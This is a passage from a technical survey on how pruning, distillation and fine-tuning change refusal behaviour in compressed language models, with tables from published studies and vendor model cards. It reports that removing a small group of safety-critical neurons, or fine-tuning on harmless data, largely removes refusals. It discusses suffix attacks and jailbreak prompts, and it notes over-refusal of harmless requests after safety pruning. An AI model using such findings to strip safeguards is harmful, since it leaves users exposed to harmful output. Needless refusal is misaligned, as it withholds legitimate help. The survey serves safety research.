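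They then scored each unit by how much its activation varied across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. Each unit got one score on refusals and another on ordinary tasks. They sorted the units into four groups by comparing the two scores: safety-critical units, which matter only for refusal; utility-critical units, which matter only for general ability; complex units, which matter for both; and redundant units, which matter for neither.

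The table shows what happened when Li and Kim removed three of these groups. Accuracy is the average on six multiple-choice tests. The last two columns give harmful compliance with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request.

| Model | Units removed | Share of units | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Harmful compliance, system prompt (%) | Harmful compliance, no system prompt (%) |
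|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 0% | 6.5 | 58.3 | 3 | 18 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety-critical | 1.3% | 6.8 | 56.9 | 19 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Utility-critical | 13.3% | 180 | 42.7 | 23 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Redundant | 14.8% | 8.3 | 55.5 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 0% | 7.7 | 61.2 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Safety-critical | 1.4% | 9.1 | 57.6 | 80 | 93 |
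| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Utility-critical | 6.8% | 269 | 44.4 | 16 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Redundant | 6.6% | 8.5 | 60.8 | 1 | 24 |

Safety-critical weights seem to cluster, since removing just over 1% of whole units stopped most refusals and lowered accuracy by one to four points. But in Llama 2, the system prompt kept harmful compliance down to 19%, so the remaining units could still produce refusals when the prompt encouraged them.

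Removing the utility-critical units ruined Llama 3's text prediction, but the model still complied with few harmful requests. Compliance rose from 2% to 16% with a system prompt and fell from 29% to 24% without one. Either the model could still refuse after losing most of its other abilities, or the test counted garbled answers as safe.

Removing the redundant units hardly affected refusal, which makes them the most useful finding for a developer who wants a smaller model, but they make up only 15% of Llama 2 and 7% of Llama 3. Li and Kim did not link the utility-critical units to refusal either. Including them raises the shares to 28% and 13%, but removing them would ruin the model. Nearly all the rest are complex units, about 71% of Llama 2 and 85% of Llama 3. Sreenivas and colleagues removed nearly half of Llama 3.1 8B, and a cut that deep almost certainly reaches complex units. Damage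 to the small safety-critical group can explain how a light cut might remove refusal alone, but after a deep cut, damage to the shared, complex units is probably at least as important.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also reports that safety neurons are sparse but overlap heavily with the neurons for helpfulness. These studies did not sort neurons by the range of their weights, so they do not test Martra's suggestion that alignment sits in neurons with small ranges.

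Units can also change roles during later training. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly, the set of harmless instructions that Budathoki and colleagues used for distillation. More than half of the safety-critical units became complex units, and some complex units became utility-critical. The share of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.3% to 18.8%. Freezing the safety-critical and complex units during fine-tuning limited the rise to 9.0%.

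Freezing weights was less effective in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 50 ordinary examples, it failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. Freezing the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety during fine-tuning did not change this figure. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism. Even if a developer protects safety-critical units during pruning, the model could therefore still stop refusing harmful requests after recovery training on harmless data.

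### How calibration text affects what survives

Calibration on ordinary text gives low scores to neurons that activate mainly on harmful prompts. The following invented example shows this for four neurons, using Minitron's scoring formula. One calibration set has four ordinary samples, and the other has three ordinary samples and one harmful request.

| Neuron | Activation on ordinary text | Activation on harmful request | Score, ordinary set | Score, mixed set |
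|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose neuron D helps produce refusals, and the developer removes the one neuron with the lowest score. With the ordinary set, that neuron is D. With the mixed set, D's score is √(3 × 0.05² + 0.90²) = 0.90, so the developer removes C instead.

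In a calibration set of 1,024 samples, the size used for Minitron, D would outscore C only if at least 111 samples were harmful requests. If the developer removed two of the four neurons, D would be one of them even with the mixed set, because A and B both score higher.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the effect of calibration data directly. They set half the weights of two aligned Llama models to zero, chosen by a score that multiplies each weight's size by the activity of its input. They calculated the score once on harmful requests with refusals and once on harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse. In the suffix attack, the request ends with a string of characters chosen to stop the model from refusing.

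| Model | Test | Unpruned | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Plain request | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | Suffix attack | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain request | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Suffix attack | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the extra failures under the suffix attack but made little difference on plain requests. It reduced Llama 2's general ability somewhat. Its average accuracy on five tests was 59.5% when calibrated on refusals and 61.2% on harmless instructions. For Llama 3, the two averages were almost equal, at 61.4% and 61.7%.

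The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the calibration refusals and the test requests came from the same dataset, AdvBench. Chhabra and Khalili also removed individual weights, which gives finer control than removing whole neurons. Their result supports including refusals in the calibration data but does not show how much this would protect a width-pruned model.

They attribute the loss of refusal to a change in the refusal direction, using the same kind of measure that Budathoki and colleagues applied to distilled students. In every compressed model they tested, a single direction still controlled refusal. Quantization barely changed this direction, while pruning often changed it a lot. However, the size of the change did not predict which pruned model refused more. For Llama 2, the cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.35 after calibration on refusals and 0.54 after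 calibration on harmless instructions, yet the model calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better. Llama 3 showed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.73 and 0.90. The directions sometimes came from different layers or token positions before and after pruning, which could lower the similarity without any loss of refusal.

The original refusal direction is still useful for repairing pruned models. Chhabra and Khalili strengthened it in one layer of each model, without any training. For the Llama 2 model calibrated on harmless instructions, this lowered failures under the suffix attack by 41%, from 24% of requests to about 14%. It lowered Llama 3's failures by only about a sixth. General accuracy barely changed in either model.

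### Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning

Dynamic pruning selects neurons while the model runs, so a developer doesn't have to choose one permanent set. The full model stays in memory, but it uses only some of its channels for each batch of prompts, which saves computation. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing dynamic method, Probe Pruning, into Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which is designed to protect refusal.

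Before deployment, AAPP records how active each channel is on general text, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts. When new prompts arrive, it runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead as a probe. It then converts the probe's channel activity into a distribution p and compares it with the stored distributions for harmless and harmful prompts, q_safe and q_harm. The prompts count as risky when p is closer to q_harm by some margin τ:

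KL(p‖q_safe) − KL(p‖q_harm) ≥ τ

The paper describes the test this way, but its printed formula reverses the two terms, which would flag harmless prompts instead.

For ordinary prompts, AAPP keeps the channels with the highest pruning scores. For risky prompts, it first keeps the channels that were most active on the stored harmful prompts, then adds the highest-scoring channels from the rest. In the main experiments, it removed 30% of the channels. For risky prompts, it chose 30% of all channels by activity and another 40% by score.

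The selection rule does not establish that the reserved channels are "alignment-critical", as the paper calls them, because it would also select a channel that is active on all inputs, like neuron A in the invented example. Li and Kim's comparison of two scores is better suited to finding channels that matter mainly for refusal.

With AAPP, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57% of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning. This difference of 19 percentage points is the headline 50% relative gain at equal compute. The relative gain was 13% for Gemma 3 12B and apparently 37% for Qwen2.5 14B, although the text attributes the 37% figure to Llama.

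AAPP raised Llama's accuracy from roughly 60% to 74%, where Patel and colleagues counted the unpruned model's decisions about harmful and harmless prompts as correct. This suggests that the models did not simply refuse more of everything. Choosing channels at random gave a refusal rate of 32%, only six points below ordinary Probe Pruning. Probe Pruning's score, which is designed to preserve general ability, therefore protected refusal little better than random selection.

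AAPP can restore a channel whenever a prompt looks risky, but width pruning removes channels permanently. A developer could still reserve some neurons during width pruning, as AAPP does, but these would take up space on every prompt, leaving fewer neurons for everything else.

### Pruning that makes a model safer

Pruning can also increase refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that aligned models still contain small subnetworks, learned before alignment, that produce harmful answers. They collected safe and unsafe answers from a model and looked for weights that were much more important for the unsafe answers than for the safe ones. They then zeroed about 3% of the model's weights over several rounds, recalculating the weights' importance each time.

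The table shows the results for three aligned models from Mistral. Usefulness is the MT-Bench grade out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| 7B, pruned | 1.2 | 46.0 | 7.13 |
| 12B, original | 24.2 | 17.7 | 8.78 |
| 12B, pruned | 4.3 | 25.3 | 7.67 |
| 23B, original | 15.8 | 16.3 | 8.90 |
| 23B, pruned | 3.8 | 24.3 | 8.06 |

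The pruned models gave far fewer unsafe answers, but all three became less useful and refused more harmless requests, with the 7B model refusing twice as many. The results were also sensitive to which weights were removed. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights in a single uniform pass, the 7B model's usefulness fell to 2.70 and it still gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of requests.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues because the two groups removed different weights. Some weights in an aligned model favour refusing and others favour answering, and the model's behaviour depends on the balance between them. In another invented example, suppose a harmful request produces a push of 3 towards refusal and 1 towards answering. The probability of refusal is then σ(3 − 1) = 0.88, where σ is the function used in DPO. Removing the weights that favour refusal lowers this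 to σ(−1) = 0.27, while removing those that favour answering raises it to σ(3) = 0.95.

The same picture can explain the over-refusal. If a harmless request that sounds dangerous produces a push of 1 towards refusal and 2 towards answering, the model refuses with probability σ(1 − 2) = 0.27. Reducing the push towards answering from 2 to 1 raises this probability to σ(1 − 1) = 0.50.

Both studies provide some evidence for this balance. After pruning, the Mistral 7B model gave less probability to the opening words of unsafe answers and more to refusals. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights least important for refusal slightly improved Llama 2's resistance to attacks. The starting models also differed, since Llama 2 already refused most harmful requests and so had more refusals to lose, while the Mistral models gave many unsafe answers that pruning could prevent.

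A developer who prunes for size targets neither set of weights, so refusal could rise or fall. It fell in all four models in the layer-removal experiments by Dhoka and colleagues. Si and colleagues removed individual weights, which leaves the model the same size, so their results do not show that cutting whole neurons could make a small model safer.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

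A pruned student differs from most distilled students because it inherits weights from a larger model. Research on subliminal learning suggests that shared weights could help a teacher pass on traits that the training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

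Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point of teacher and student. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let both models start from the same weights, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student trains to match those outputs by squared error, its first step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

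δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any text tends to move the student in the teacher's direction, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. This does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require the same starting weights.

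Later work has shown that it is not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small base models, mostly from the Pythia family. They counted how often a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column covers only the students that exceeded every control.

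| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |

Transfer between different models was therefore possible but much weaker. Shared starting weights made a large difference in the Pythia model family but not in the OLMo family. In OLMo, 37% of students passed the test when they shared starting weights but not training text, and 48% when they shared training text but not starting weights.

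Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation on ordinary text. This needed less training than the number lists and gave more consistent results. Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Removing those names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens reduced transfer sharply but did not eliminate it. By analogy, an aligned teacher might pass on a little of its tendency to refuse through the probabilities it gives to words such as "Sorry" on harmless text.

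This may not restore refusal in a pruned model, for two reasons. First, Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared in aligned models when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it with full training, but in a base model of only 160 million parameters. Second, the effect can depend on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% originally.

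The argument from shared weights also applies less directly after pruning. It assumes that the student and teacher started from the same weights, but a student pruned from an aligned teacher starts as a copy of the finished teacher with some weights removed. Training cannot restore those weights. A student pruned from a base model and taught by the aligned version of that model comes closer to meeting the assumption, although pruning still changes how the remaining weights affect the output.

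The layer-pruned Qwen model of Dhoka and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. When it was retrained on the original model's answers without the pool of harmful requests, any transfer through the other answers was too weak to restore the original's refusals. This result comes from one model trained by SFT on about a million tokens, so a longer run or on-policy distillation could give a different result.

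### Distillation after unlearning

Shared weights may also carry abilities that alignment has hidden. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an ability, but a little further training often brings it back, which suggests that the weights still hold much of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes using such a model to teach a student with random starting weights. The student learned the teacher's visible behaviour, and the suppressed ability was much harder to restore by further training than in the teacher.

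Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the paper also tests a cheaper method called UNDO. It creates the student by shrinking the teacher's weights and adding noise:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how far the student moves from the teacher. The student is an exact copy of the teacher at α = 0 and keeps none of its weights at α = 1. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger perturbations made the suppressed ability harder to recover.

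Pruning followed by distillation resembles UNDO, since it also damages a copy of the teacher and then repairs it. A pruned student might therefore lose some of the harmful abilities that training had suppressed in its teacher. But width pruning usually leaves the remaining weights unchanged, whereas UNDO changes every weight, so a pruned student may keep far more of these abilities than a student made with UNDO. Refusal also differs from unlearning, because a teacher that refuses to explain something may still contain the knowledge and may reveal parts of it in answers to harmless questions.

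Applying either line of research to width-pruned models is conjecture. A direct test would distill one aligned teacher into two students of the same shape, using only harmless prompts. One student would be pruned from the teacher's base model, and the other would start from random weights. If the pruned student refused more harmful requests, the inherited weights would be helping to pass on refusal. Training both students further on harmful examples could then show which one recovered the suppressed abilities sooner.

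## Released models that were aligned after compression

Several developers avoid the problem of inherited refusal by following route A. They prune a base model, which has almost no alignment to lose, and then align the small model. Their published scores are for the aligned model, so readers have to work out how much of each score comes from the pruned weights and how much from the later training.

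### Minitron before alignment

Sreenivas and colleagues established the approach in 2024 with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. They first adapted each teacher to NVIDIA's data, which they call teacher correction. Without it, the teacher gave poorer guidance, perhaps because token frequencies differ between the new text and the old. Correction reduced the loss by more than 6% but had little effect on the teacher's own test scores. It also worked when run in parallel with distillation.

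They then pruned and distilled the models, using 380 billion tokens for the Mistral student, about four times as many as for the Llama students. The small models inherited a great deal at this point, but it was a base model's skill at predicting text. When Muralidharan and colleagues briefly distilled a model with random starting weights, its divergence from the teacher was still 2.34, compared with 0.37 for their width-pruned model of similar size.

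### The alignment recipe

Sreenivas and colleagues gave all their models the same two stages of SFT and two rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). NVIDIA had developed the method for a much larger model, described in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). SFT for that model began with code because training on every task at once caused conflicts between tasks. The first stage used about 800,000 programming examples, and the second used 200,000 examples from a mix of tasks, including a few from the first stage to limit forgetting.

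DPO uses only the information that one answer is better than another. RPO also uses how much better it is, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, explain. A separate reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts the language model until its own preference matches the difference between the scores:

a = β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

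b = η [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]

L_RPO = σ(b) ln[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) ln[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

Here a is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer y_w and away from the worse answer y_l. The term b is the difference between the two answers' reward model scores r, scaled by η. The loss is zero when a equals b.

Suppose the score difference b is 0.2 for one pair of answers and 3 for another, and a is 0 for both at the start of training. DPO increases a with strength 1 − σ(a), which starts at 0.5 for both pairs and never reaches zero. RPO uses strength σ(b) − σ(a), which starts at 0.05 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second, and falls to zero when a reaches b. The model therefore doesn't unlearn a good answer just because another was slightly better. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of RPO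 in which b is infinite.

With RPO, how strongly a model learns to refuse depends on the reward model. If the reward model scores a refusal only slightly above a harmful answer, the model being trained learns only a slight preference for refusing.

NVIDIA published scores after each stage for the 340B model, which also had a round of DPO before three rounds of RPO. The IFEval column gives the strict score for whole prompts.

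| 340B model after | IFEval | MT-Bench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 46.4 | 6.79 | 70.7 |
| General SFT | 61.4 | 7.99 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 61.7 | 7.90 | 67.1 |
| First round of RPO | 78.2 | 8.21 | 70.7 |
| Third round of RPO | 79.9 | 8.22 | 73.2 |

The IFEval score rose by 16.5 points in the first round of RPO, after barely changing under DPO. The new loss may not explain the whole gain, because the RPO stage also used more answer pairs (300,000 instead of 160,000) and filtered them less strictly.

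For instruction-following prompts in the training data, NVIDIA used a program to check which answers obeyed the instructions and treated those answers as better. IFEval scores answers the same way, so a high score after this training may overstate how well a model follows instructions that a program can't check.

The 340B model also learned from the SFT data to decline requests it could not carry out, such as tasks that need internet access. This is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

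### Scores of the aligned 4B models

The table compares Meta's aligned 8B model with the two models that Sreenivas and colleagues pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and then aligned. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Test | 4B, width-pruned | 4B, depth-pruned | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average of four versions) | 79.5 | 66.8 | 80.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.19 | 7.78 |
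| HumanEval | 47.0 | 42.7 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 71.1 | 83.8 |
| MMLU | 59.9 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| BFCL | 55.0 | 55.9 | 44.3 |

The two pruned models had the same original, the same amount of distillation and the same alignment recipe, so the width-pruned model's 12.8-point lead on IFEval probably comes from the shape of the pruned network. The lead can't come from inherited alignment, since both started from a base model. The width-pruned base probably learned more from the same alignment training. It was not better at everything, though, as the depth-pruned model scored slightly higher on MMLU and BFCL.

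Alignment training also narrowed the gap in mathematics. Before alignment, the width-pruned model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and the depth-pruned model 16.8%, a gap of 24 points. After alignment, the depth-pruned model scored 71.1% and the gap was 9 points. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the base models were tested with five worked examples before each question and the aligned models with none, but the depth-pruned model's improvement is far too large for that to explain. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that the depth-pruned base model was still badly weakened after distillation, and suggests that good performance may also require curated data and several stages of alignment.

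The width-pruned model's instruction-following score of 79.5 and the original's 80.4 don't show how much of that ability the pruned model retained. The 80.4 belongs to a model that Meta aligned with its own data and methods, and the pruned model never had that alignment. Dividing the scores therefore compares two companies' post-training on networks of different sizes. The result is 99% for instruction-following, 65% for HumanEval and 124% for BFCL, which can't be a retention rate because it exceeds 100%.

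The 80.4 also comes from Meta's paper, whereas Sreenivas and colleagues measured the 79.5 themselves. NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy* (2024) gives Meta's model 79.7, which would make the two models' scores nearly equal. To measure the loss from pruning, NVIDIA would have had to align the unpruned Llama base with its own recipe, and the Minitron paper doesn't include such a model.

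Sreenivas and colleagues tested instruction-following, conversation, mathematics, code, knowledge and function calling, but the paper's tables include no test of refusal or over-refusal. They released only the base models with the paper, so outsiders could not use those models to measure how the alignment stages had affected refusal.

### The aligned 8B model

According to NVIDIA's figures, an 8B model pruned from Mistral NeMo 12B and then aligned beat Mistral's own aligned 12B model on most tests.

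| Test | Minitron 8B, aligned by NVIDIA | Mistral NeMo 12B, aligned by Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.86 | 8.10 |
| HumanEval | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 79.8 |
| BFCL | 67.6 | 47.9 |

The smaller model's IFEval score was 130% of the larger one's. The 12B figure looks sound, since NVIDIA's *Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct* gives a similar 62.9. NVIDIA's recipe is the obvious reason for the smaller model's lead, and its program-checked training pairs may explain why that lead is so large on IFEval. The 12B model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, where another model grades open conversation.

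NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B and its reward model to generate the alignment data for the 8B model. The 8B model therefore learned its alignment from a larger model, but not from the one it was pruned from. This combines routes A and C, described earlier.

Instruction-following also declined less than programming in a smaller model from the same family. A long-context version of the 8B model scored 83.7 on IFEval and 69.9 on HumanEval, according to NVIDIA's *mistral nemo minitron 8b 128k instruct*. The 2B model in NVIDIA's *mistral nemo minitron 2b 128k instruct* scored 74.0 and 45.7, which is 88% of the larger model's IFEval score but only 65% of its HumanEval score. The width-pruned Llama model shows the same imbalance, so following checkable instructions seems to be one of the easier things to teach a small network.

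An outside result casts some doubt on the high IFEval scores. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists a score of 50.0 for the aligned 8B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, while NVIDIA reports 84.4. Strict and loose scoring usually differ by only a few points, so that difference can't explain the 34-point gap, but the prompt format might. In *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Instruct*, NVIDIA recommends the template used in fine-tuning and warns that the model may perform worse without it. If the prompt format is the cause, the learned behaviour depends heavily on formatting that users of an open model can change.

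NVIDIA also tested this model's safety in three ways. It used Garak, a program that probes for weaknesses such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads), and AEGIS, a set of prompts and a classifier covering 13 categories of risk. Human testers also tried to provoke harmful answers. The model card gives no results for these tests. NVIDIA describes the model's performance on safety benchmarks as excellent, but its results table has no safety column.

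### Other models aligned from the 4B-Width base

Because NVIDIA released the width-pruned 4B base model, others could align it. The most useful example is Magpie-Align's *MagpieLM-4B-Chat-v0.1*, because the same group also aligned the unpruned Llama 3.1 8B base model, as *MagpieLM-8B-Chat-v0.1*. Both were trained with two passes of SFT and one of DPO on the same synthetic data. The only notable difference in the published settings is that the 4B model's DPO learning rate was 25% lower. The pair comes close to providing the comparison missing from the Minitron paper.

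In the first three tests in the table, another language model judges answers to open-ended prompts. The last row shows how often DPO moved the model towards the better answer in answer pairs not used in training.

| Test | Pruned 4B base | Unpruned 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 24.6 | 48.4 |
| WildBench | 32.4 | 44.7 |
| Preference pairs ranked correctly (%) | 76.2 | 80.8 |

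With the same alignment data, the pruned model reached 70% of the unpruned model's score on AlpacaEval 2 and 51% on Arena-Hard. That is a much larger loss than NVIDIA's near-tie on IFEval suggests. Some of the difference must come from the tests, since writing a better answer than a strong competitor is harder than keeping to a word limit. Neither base model had been aligned beforehand, so these ratios show how much less the smaller model gained from the same data, not how much alignment it retained after pruning. A 4B model trained from scratch might also have scored below the 8B, so pruning may not explain the whole loss.

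DPO moved the pruned 4B model about half as far towards the better answers as it moved the 8B model. By the end of training, the average value of a on the held-out pairs was 0.92 in the 4B model and 1.73 in the 8B. The 4B model's lower learning rate may partly explain the difference.

Magpie-Align warns on both model cards that the models may produce unsafe content because the alignment process included no specific safety training. The models may still refuse some requests if the synthetic data included refusals, but the group published no test of this.

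NVIDIA used the same base again in 2025 for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B-v1.1*, which can reason at length before answering or reply directly. According to NVIDIA's *Supercharge Edge AI with High Accuracy Reasoning Using Llama Nemotron Nano 4B* (2025), the model's SFT data covered mathematics, code, science, safety and software tool use. Several rounds of RPO followed, using answers the model had written. NVIDIA then extended the model's context length and ran another short round of RPO to repair its reasoning. The released model merges the weights from the final SFT and RPO stages.

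The next table compares the models. It includes an earlier model from the same outside group, Magpie-Align's *MagpieLM-4B-v0.1*, which was trained with DPO on different answer pairs. The two IFEval figures for the 2025 NVIDIA model are strict scores, apparently one for whole prompts and one for single instructions.

| Model aligned from the 4B-Width base | Training after SFT | MT-Bench | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
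|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2024 | Two rounds of RPO | 6.88 | 79.5 (average of four) | – |
| MagpieLM-4B-v0.1 | DPO | 7.52 | – | 19.4 |
| MagpieLM-4B-Chat-v0.1 | DPO, different pairs | – | – | 24.6 |
| NVIDIA, 2025, direct answers | Several rounds of RPO, merging | 7.4 | 70.1 / 78.5 | – |
| NVIDIA, 2025, with reasoning | Several rounds of RPO, merging | 8.0 | 75.5 / 82.6 | – |

MT-Bench scores for models built on this one base range from 6.88 to 8.0, a wider spread than the 0.69 points separating NVIDIA's width-pruned and depth-pruned models. Small differences in the column are not reliable, because the developers may have used different judges and Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench results vary widely between training runs. Still, the later training evidently affects this score at least as much as the pruning method does.

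IFEval scores did not clearly improve between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 model's two strict scores for direct answers average 74.3, and loose scoring would raise that somewhat, bringing it near the first model's 79.5. Function calling scores on BFCL rose from 55.0 to 63.6 without reasoning and 67.9 with it. The 2025 model is the only one of the four whose developer mentions safety data in SFT, but the results published with it do not include a refusal rate.

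### Llama 3.2 and Apple's on-device model

Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, released in September 2024, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, the same model NVIDIA pruned. The pruning took a single step and reduced both the number of layers and their width. During the pretraining that followed, the small models learned from the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. Meta then aligned them in several rounds, each combining SFT, selection of the best of several sampled answers, and DPO.

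Meta's model card gives IFEval scores of 59.5 for the 1B model, 77.4 for the 3B and 80.4 for the 8B, averaged over the four versions of the score. The 3B score is close to NVIDIA's 79.5 for a somewhat larger model pruned from the same original. Meta aligned both the large model and the small ones, which removes one problem with the Minitron comparison. But each size was aligned separately, so the drop from 80.4 to 59.5 reflects how well a 1B model can learn to follow instructions rather than how much of that ability it kept through compression. The card describes work on refusals, including refusals of harmless prompts, but reports no refusal rates.

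Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, which the company described in 2024, began as a 6.4-billion-parameter model. Apple pruned only the MLP neurons, using a mask trained on 188 billion tokens. It then trained the smaller model on 6.3 trillion tokens, with targets that gave 90% of the weight to the teacher's most likely next token and 10% to the actual one. Apple reported that starting from pruned weights improved the final benchmark results by at most 2%, while distillation added about 5% on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K. After such a long training run, the inherited weights mattered much less than they did in Minitron.

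Apple aligned the model after compression, using SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Unlike NVIDIA and Meta, it published human judgements of how often the model gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts, along with IFEval scores. Apple compared the model with other companies' models, not with an aligned version of the 6.4B model, so the results describe the finished model's safety but don't show how compression affected it.

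### Ministral 3

Mistral made its small models by repeated pruning and distillation, which *Ministral 3* calls Cascade Distillation. Mistral pruned the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and distilled it, then repeated the process to reach 8 billion and again to reach 3 billion. The pruning narrowed the networks and also removed layers, leaving 40, 34 and 26 layers respectively.

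Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher for all three sizes at this stage. In a trial on the 14B model, the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher for pretraining, although the small models benefited from it during SFT. The best teacher can therefore change between stages and is not always the most capable model.

It is less clear whether the released models learned from the base or the aligned version of Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral started pruning from the base version, but in its trial, the 3B model did better with an aligned teacher. If Mistral distilled from the aligned version, even the "base" Ministral models may have picked up some aligned behaviour before their SFT.

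In the preference stage, the reward model does not simply pick one of the student's two answers. It estimates the probability p that the first is better, and the loss gives weight to both possibilities:

L = −p ln σ(a) − (1 − p) ln σ(−a)

Here *a* measures how far training has moved the model towards the first answer relative to the second. This is the RPO loss with σ(b) set to p, apart from a term that training cannot change. NVIDIA and Mistral therefore use nearly the same objective, although Mistral makes further adjustments to keep training stable. Mistral also counts any answer that loops endlessly as the worse of the two. Looping was a common fault in the pruned models in *ShortOPD*, and preference training can discourage it directly.

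The smaller aligned models lose more conversational quality than mathematical ability. The 14B scores 55.1 on Arena-Hard and the 3B scores 30.5, while accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, drops only from 90.4% to 83.0%. The comparisons omit the aligned version of the 24B original, and the benchmarks include neither IFEval nor a refusal test.

The smallest model was also the hardest to align. When Mistral made a reasoning version of the 3B, ordinary SFT produced long, repetitive answers that sometimes never ended, and Mistral had to add distillation from a larger reasoning model to fix this. Later preference training substantially improved the 14B and 8B reasoning models on chat benchmarks but not the 3B, although Mistral's human evaluators preferred the 3B with this training to the 3B without it. A recipe that works on a mildly compressed model may therefore work less well on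 a heavily compressed one.

### Releases of March 2026

The Polish model by Kinas and colleagues is a more recent example of route A. They say its preference training, a variant of DPO, significantly reduced harmful or irrelevant content, but in describing that stage they give no rate of harmful answers before or after it.

Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, NVIDIA's newest comparable release, came out the same month but does not follow route A. NVIDIA reports that it scores 82.8% on IFEval, scored by whole prompt, and 43.2% on the harder IFBench when it answers directly. The IFBench figure is imprecise, since a copy with weights stored at lower precision scored 46.9%. NVIDIA again reports no refusal test.

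These scores are higher than the 2025 model's 70.1% on apparently the same IFEval measure, but the two models have different origins. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B*, the company pruned the new model from Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which it had already aligned, and distilled it on both pretraining and post-training data. Unlike the Minitron models, this one could have inherited some of its instruction-following from the model it was pruned from.

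## Released models that were compressed after alignment

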